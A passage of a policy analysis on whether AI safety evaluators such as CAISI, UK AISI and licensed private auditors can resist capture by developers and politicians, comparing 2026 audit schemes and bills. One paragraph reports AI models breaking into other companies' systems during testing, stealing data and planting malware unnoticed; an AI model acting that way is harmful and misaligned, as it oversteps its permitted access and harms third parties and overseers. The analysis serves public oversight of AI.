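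Reynolds may be right about the risk. His argument shows that foreign developers have leverage over ministers as well as testers. A company that dislikes a British law can keep its products out of Britain without influencing anyone at UK AISI.

The European Union is a larger market and has given itself more power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or appoint outside experts to do it, and fine companies that refuse. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. The Commission's AI Office does this work but has relied partly on contractors for technical skills. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million for outside help with safety evaluations. The AI Office therefore has stronger legal powers than UK AISI, but it will need enough experts of its own to judge its contractors'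 work.

### CAISSI in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run what was then CAISI, but replaced him within days. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that he was still being onboarded. An official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI.

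Burns would have had a conflict of interest in judging Anthropic's models. But the department did not say it was worried he would be too lenient, and the motive Transformer reports is unrelated to leniency.

His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.

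On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government.

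CAISI had some of the best technical staff in Washington, but nobody had to listen to them, and their results do not seem to have counted for much. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, CAISI had apparently tested the models only days before. Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

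The pause did not cover every assessment. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. In July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee that studies competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to explain the leadership changes and the halt in publication. His letter cites reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

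In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

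On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. Officially, the centre still reports to the director of NIST.

### Security reasons and the critics' reply

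The administration had reasons to be careful. The Wall Street Journal linked the pause to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Attackers could learn from a public report which model to use and what it does well. The NSA also has expertise and secret information that a small civilian office lacks.

A White House official told The Information that trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions about AI. Given the centre's experience in June, this change could make it more useful. ABC News reports that some people think closer ties to the president would give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

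Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the tech industry. Not all of these critics oppose Trump. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. In a letter that Senator Budd's office (2026) released in June, he argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models.

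The security argument is strongest for details of how a model attacks a system and much weaker for overall results. UK AISI published how often GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded, how long it took and what it cost, and none of those figures would help anyone repeat the attack.

Some of the government's other decisions are harder to defend on security grounds. Removing a description of testing agreements protects no dangerous knowledge. Khanna also cites reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Such findings are of little use to a hacker, and the administration's own AI plan had directed CAISI to do that work.

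### Political control and capture

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires that developers set out to weaken CAISI, and there is little evidence that they did. OpenAI had publicly called for a stronger CAISI about a week before the news of the pause. It may have wanted a voluntary evaluator in place of a stricter regulator, but that doesn't mean it wanted the evaluator to be silent. The known instructions came from the White House, so political control fits the evidence better than capture by developers.

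Political control can still help developers. A company that can influence the president does not need to win over the testers. If CAISI publishes its findings about Chinese models but not American ones, American companies avoid bad publicity whether or not they asked for this.

UK AISI is close to politicians too. Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In October the institute was one of the bodies behind the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release promoting the government's measures. These connections give UK AISI the influence that CAISI lacked in June. They would also make it easier for a prime minister to pressure the institute, which has no law of its own to protect it.

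Several defences against capture by developers make an evaluator more vulnerable to political interference. Public funding frees it from relying on developers' fees, but lets politicians cut its budget. A ban on hiring from developers would leave it with fewer people who know enough to tell a minister that he is wrong about a model. Moving it into the centre of government makes companies take it more seriously, but also brings it closer to the people most likely to interfere.

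Protecting an evaluator from politicians can also help developers. If nobody can dismiss the evaluator's head, a lenient head may stay for years. An evaluator that tries to raise its own income to avoid budget cuts will probably end up asking developers for money.

### Fixed terms, publication and foreign evaluators

A law could give the head of CAISSI a fixed term and allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. That would have made it harder to remove Burns, and strict rules on shares and recusal could have guarded against bias towards Anthropic. But a fixed term did not stop Trump from dismissing a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025. It also can't keep a head from resigning or make anyone listen to the head's advice. Transformer argues that writing the centre's duties into law, as pending bills would, could at least make it harder for a hostile administration to get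 rid of the centre.

A duty to publish would help evaluators resist pressure from both developers and the White House, because it would apply no matter who objected. For example, the law could require a report within 30 days of a model's release. The evaluator could leave out details that would help an attacker, but it would have to tell readers if a conclusion depended on them, as METR may do when Anthropic redacts its reports. It would also have to state how many assessments it had withheld completely. A congressional committee or an inspector general with security clearance could read the full versions.

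While access remains voluntary, such a duty could discourage developers from sharing their models. It therefore needs to come with a power to compel access, or with consequences for companies that refuse.

Having evaluators in several countries makes it harder for one government to keep a result quiet. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten countries besides Britain. The arrangement has already had some effect, since UK AISI kept publishing findings about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models after the White House told CAISI to stop.

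But these evaluators are not fully independent, because most leading developers are American. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States and two other countries each test a model, and that each has a 30% chance of suppressing a bad result. If they decide separately, the chance that all three stay silent is less than 3%. If there is also a 20% chance that the US government stops American companies from sharing the model abroad, which would leave the two foreign evaluators with nothing to report, the overall chance of silence rises to about 8%.

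That danger is realistic, given that the Commerce Department has already used export controls on Anthropic's models. If such controls cut off foreign evaluators, they could still test open-weight models, but they would have to wait months for one as capable as the models they had lost.

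## Do the new AI audit schemes guard against capture?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, under an accord that AI chief executives signed with President Trump in September. Three bills in Congress would make outside checks compulsory. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme, and the European Union's code of practice calls for independent evaluation.

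Several of these schemes rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to audit AI developers. The table compares the schemes on six points that affect whether an auditor can be both competent and candid. The entries for the two newest bills come from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and those for Connecticut come from Weil. A dash means that these sources do not describe the point.

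| Scheme | Who selects the auditor? | Who pays? | Who grants access? | Who may publish? | Who checks the auditor's skill? | What if the developer ignores a finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Developer, voluntarily | No published rule; a board committee oversees findings | Nobody; no qualifications set | No set penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Developer, which faces fines if it refuses | Developer, with redactions; the government gets the report directly | Commerce Department | Commerce can halt a model if catastrophe is imminent |
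| MONITOR Act | — | — | — | — | — | Government can refuse to approve a release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government | Government, as employer | Developer, by law | — | Government, as employer | Government can block a release |
| Connecticut pilot | Company | Company | — | — | State consumer-protection department | Company may go without certification |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Usually the developer | Developer, as the code requires | Results go to the EU's AI Office; confidentiality terms limit the rest | Developer, using the code's criteria | European Commission can investigate and fine |

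None of the three congressional bills is law. Only the SAFE AI Act clearly takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

### What the White House accord requires

According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord's four points include internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, outside assessments, and a committee of independent board members to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

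On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines. By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement and names no auditor for any of the six companies.

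Under the deadlines, a company could hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to check it against. The company will also write those standards itself, so a clean report might show only that it followed lenient rules.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could assess controls it helped design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but she is right that the accord leaves these points undefined. Anthropic could meet the December deadline by giving the job to METR, which already has a team inside the company and can publish its risk analysis without the company's approval. Another developer could meet it by paying a consulting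 firm to spend two weeks reading policies.

The government has some leverage even without a set penalty. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders have warned companies against "inadequate corrective action". The administration also used export controls against Anthropic's models in June. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so a developer cannot know in advance how the government would respond if it ignored an auditor. An administration could punish one company and overlook the same conduct at another. The task force has 120 days from 15 October, until 12 February, to settle how the government should handle AI. That is less than two weeks after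 the last of the companies' deadlines.

### The case for licensed private auditors

Supporters of IVOs think that detailed safety rules written by legislators and enforced by civil servants would fail, because officials understand frontier models less well than developers do and the rules would soon be out of date.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, proposes "regulatory markets". Governments would set the level of safety they want and license private regulators, and AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete to find better methods, and the government would hold them accountable for reaching that level of safety. Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which he calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom turned his version into model legislation.

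Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, base their argument on two disclosures made in July. After OpenAI reported that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked its own records and found that months earlier its models had broken into the systems of three other companies, after a contractor mistakenly gave a test set-up internet access. The models took data from one company and left malware at another. Nobody had noticed at the time, and the public learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

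This is a good argument for giving outsiders access to a developer's records. An IVO reading the logs might have found the break-ins sooner, and a legal duty to report would have let it disclose them without Anthropic's consent. It is a weaker argument for using private organizations, because government inspectors with the same access could have done the same work.

The stronger reason to use private bodies is that they can pay more than the civil service and change their methods without waiting for a new regulation. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing IVOs instead of fixing technical standards in law. Fathom adds that the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". Fathom, whose chief executive is Freedman, has an interest in the bill's success.

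### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill in the House in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards, but it would leave stronger state laws in place. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* explains that the July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on third-party audits of frontier developers. The rules described below come from that July text, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

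The scheme provides for two kinds of audit. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check that the developer follows its own safety framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. This auditor would need relevant experience but no licence.

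A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework was good enough, including for models it used only internally. This judgment matters more than checking compliance, because a company can comply fully with a weak framework.

The IVO would get much firmer access than METR has. The developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request, or risk fines of up to $1 million a day. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO would have to describe any material limits in its report.

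The IVO would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. This makes it harder for a developer to get a finding softened before officials see it, though the July text does not forbid an IVO from discussing a draft with its client. METR, by contrast, sent Anthropic drafts of its review before publication.

The public would learn less. Within 30 days the developer would have to publish a summary and a copy of the report, and explain any redactions made to protect trade secrets, security and the like. The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could ask the Commerce Department to review redactions that looked excessive. But nobody could get the reports from the department through a freedom-of-information request.

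### Finding a fault and getting it fixed

After receiving a report, a developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was adequate, and the developer would have to pass this opinion to the government. If the IVO later learned that its assessment was no longer valid, it would have seven days to report that.

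These deadlines would make a disagreement hard to hide, but the July text does not directly require the developer to make the repair. A company could meet its duty to respond by replying on time that it disagreed. The Commerce Department's regulations would have to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", so officials might add such a requirement, but the bill leaves them to decide how.

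The government's strongest power, to suspend a model's development or use, applies only in an emergency. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then order a suspension. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

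If an IVO found that a developer's monitoring missed half of the misbehaviour planted in a test, that would be a serious weakness, but the Secretary might not be able to call it imminently catastrophic. Similarly, the leak at Davis-Besse stayed below the legal limit for years while the damage grew.

Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, similarly said in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside evaluations need standards for measurement, a way to report failures to people outside the company and a duty to fix them. She added that these evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise" without a clear division of responsibilities.

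### Would IVOs go easy on the companies that hire them?

Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs. Competition would then reward IVOs for finding better methods, but also for being easy for developers to work with. Which effect is stronger depends on what an IVO would lose by being lenient.

Under the House of Representatives text, the Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection. The IVO could keep its licence if it showed that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This is a good rule because it gives auditors a selfish reason to put unwelcome findings in writing.

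Another clause, however, would make licensed IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury, and the victim would need clear and convincing evidence. Immunity might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, since one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt them. But it would also remove one of the penalties for a careless report.

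The earlier invented example shows how these clauses interact. The auditor stood to lose $30 million if someone exposed a lenient report, and the chance of exposure was 10%. Candour would cost it an expected $5 million in lost work. Suppose immunity reduces the possible loss by $10 million and the threat to the licence adds $40 million. The possible loss is then $60 million, so leniency costs an expected $6 million, which is more than candour costs. If the chance of exposure is only 5%, though, leniency costs an expected $3 million and is again the better choice for the auditor.

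The licence is therefore a deterrent only if the government is likely to find out. The July text would let the Commerce Department back-check an IVO's findings by ordering an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" them. It does not require a set number of back-checks, or that a different IVO do them.

The standard that IVOs apply would also make leniency hard to prove. Protection against catastrophe is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Two honest auditors could agree on a model's risks and still disagree about its benefits, so a lenient auditor could defend a favorable verdict as an honest difference of judgment. The department would have a better chance of catching poor work if its regulations broke the question into narrower ones, such as whether a particular safeguard stops a particular attack.

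Gujarat's experience is a reason to doubt that licences are enough. Its pollution auditors could lose their certification for a false report, yet false reports were common while factories chose and paid the auditors. An IVO would be more visible and have more to lose, but it would also have fewer possible clients, so displeasing any one of them would be riskier.

Congress could keep private auditors and remove much of this pressure by having the Commerce Department assign each developer an IVO from the licensed pool for a fixed term. The developer could still pay for the audit.

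### Who would check the IVOs?

An applicant for a licence would have to submit its proposed tests, its staff's technical qualifications and a plan for keeping its methods current. The department could grant the licence only if it found that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Expert panels could advise the department.

Officials would therefore need to know enough to recognise a bad plan. The July text does not require applicants to show that they can find deliberately planted faults, though the department could add such a test through its regulations. If it relied on applicants' qualifications and paperwork, it might license organisations that were good at writing plans but poor at finding faults.

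The bill also leaves the definition of "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" to the regulations. A strict definition could exclude even METR, because it uses developers' models for free and some of its staff have friends at AI companies, while a loose one might admit a consulting firm that earns most of its income from developers. The bill calls for disclosure of funding and for IVOs to audit their own staff for conflicts of interest, but it sets no cooling-off period and no limit on income from one client.

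Political control is another risk. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who licenses IVOs and would have the final say on emergency orders, so a Secretary could get friendly IVOs licensed or decline to act on a warning. Administration officials have already told the department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its reviews.

State attorneys general would provide some protection, because they could opt in to receive reports and could sue a developer for penalties. However, a state's case would have to pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations. The revised bill also leaves stronger state laws in place, which should make it harder for one administration to weaken the whole system.

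### Approval before release, and evaluators inside the company

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses IVOs but would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. This requirement would make it much harder for a developer to ignore an auditor's findings. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

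An approval requirement also gives the government more power that it could abuse. An administration could delay a disfavored company's models on a pretext, or approve a favored company's models despite a bad report. Publishing the auditor's findings alongside each decision would help outsiders judge whether the findings justified it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, goes further. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The models would have to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could also require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a certain level of human oversight. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

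This removes the developer's power over who does the evaluation and whether it is funded, as the NRC's resident inspector program does at nuclear plants. The evaluators could still become too friendly with the company or fail to understand what they saw. They would also answer to a government that might not want bad news.

The testing centre would need many more people. Placing a six-person team, like METR's at Anthropic, at each of six developers would take 36 people, plus others to run tests at headquarters and cover for absences. The centre is small and was not hiring at the end of September, and federal pay rules would make it hard to compete with developers for staff.

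Most of the draft bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing quickly. But the testing centre could use the time to recruit and train evaluators if Congress funded it at the start.

A coalition of campaign groups has asked Senate leaders for binding standards written by the government and for audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published their letter (ARI, 2026). The White House accord meets neither demand. The FRONTIER Act would make audits mandatory, but a developer could still choose its auditor.

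### Connecticut, California and the EU code

States have tried to attract developers to IVOs by offering legal protection. A law Connecticut enacted in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. Weil explains that certification by one of them would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have gone further by shielding developers from liability if they met standards set by a private body accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed this session. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

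A legal shield makes a certificate more valuable, which makes a lenient certifier more attractive. If a developer expected lawsuits to cost it $50 million, full protection would be worth up to that amount, far more than the cost of an audit. Victims would also lose the chance to show in court that the IVO had been wrong. Connecticut's partial version is safer because a court can still examine what happened. Its pilot may also provide the first evidence of how IVOs behave, although companies that volunteer for certification are probably more careful than others.

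Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They are exempt if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early, for example through a public call, and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

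The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, since the developer might otherwise have to hire someone incompetent. But the developer sets the terms of the work. If it offered three days of testing and a strict confidentiality agreement, good evaluators might decline, and the developer could truthfully report that it had found nobody. The EU's AI Office could guard against this by asking which evaluators the developer had approached, and what time, access and publication rights it had offered them.

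### A standards body run by the industry

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed creating a body to test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited by Rubio-Licht. The idea came from an essay that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, published in July. He based the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under SEC supervision. Elon Musk has separately suggested that developers test one another's models, including those of leading Chinese companies.

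Such a body would have little trouble finding experts. Rivals also have a motive to find each other's faults, which ordinary auditors may lack. But tests strict enough to delay releases would hurt all the companies, so they might agree on standards that everyone could pass. They could also write rules that favored large companies and kept out small ones, the kind of capture that Stigler described. A government supervisor with its own experts could limit both dangers.

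Developers are already trying to shape the laws that would govern them. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Lawmakers need developers' technical advice, and lobbying is not in itself capture. It would become a sign of capture if Congress repeatedly weakened its bills at developers' request and the public ended up less safe.

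### Can a mandate produce rubber stamps?

If a law requires more audits than skilled people can carry out, developers will still find someone to sign the reports. Freedman and Hadfield think the talent is already available. They name METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, along with security companies and the large audit firms, and argue that the field lacks a system that rewards independent checks. A mandate would create steady demand, and engineers who now see few jobs outside AI developers might join an evaluator.

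They are probably right that demand would increase supply, but this would take time. The specialist evaluators they name are small. The audit firms have many more people, who know how to examine records and controls but may not understand how models fail. Desai says an assessment needs both kinds of expertise. She cites a new service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. But testing a customer-service agent is far easier than judging whether a frontier model could hide its aims.

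The White House accord carries the greatest risk of rubber-stamp audits. Six companies agreed on 3 December to hire auditors within four weeks, but the accord sets no minimum qualifications for auditors and no completion date. Auditors therefore need not rush, but a developer could also let the work drag on indefinitely. Outsiders could learn much from the contracts if the companies published the scope, the fee and the number of working days. A fee far below Brundage and colleagues' minimum of $300,000 for a basic audit would suggest that the audit was superficial.

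Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Commerce Department had licensed the first one able to take a client. This avoids an impossible deadline, but the year would begin for every developer even if that IVO could take only one client. The IVO might then spread a small staff across several companies, and the department would be reluctant to revoke the licence of the only auditor available.

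The wait for a first audit could also be long. If the July text became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the department then licensed the first IVO on 1 October, developers would have until October 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until April 2029. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 less than eight months apart, so several generations of models could come out before anyone completed an audit.

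A narrower start would be quicker. Evaluators could first check a few claims that existing teams know how to test, and state what they had not examined. The law could add harder questions as more evaluators passed tests with planted faults. The July text provides one way to judge how quickly to add them, because it would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many IVOs existed, how much work they could take on and how independent they were. The first report would be due a year after the law passed, leaving Congress nine months in this example to change the requirement before developers had to comply.
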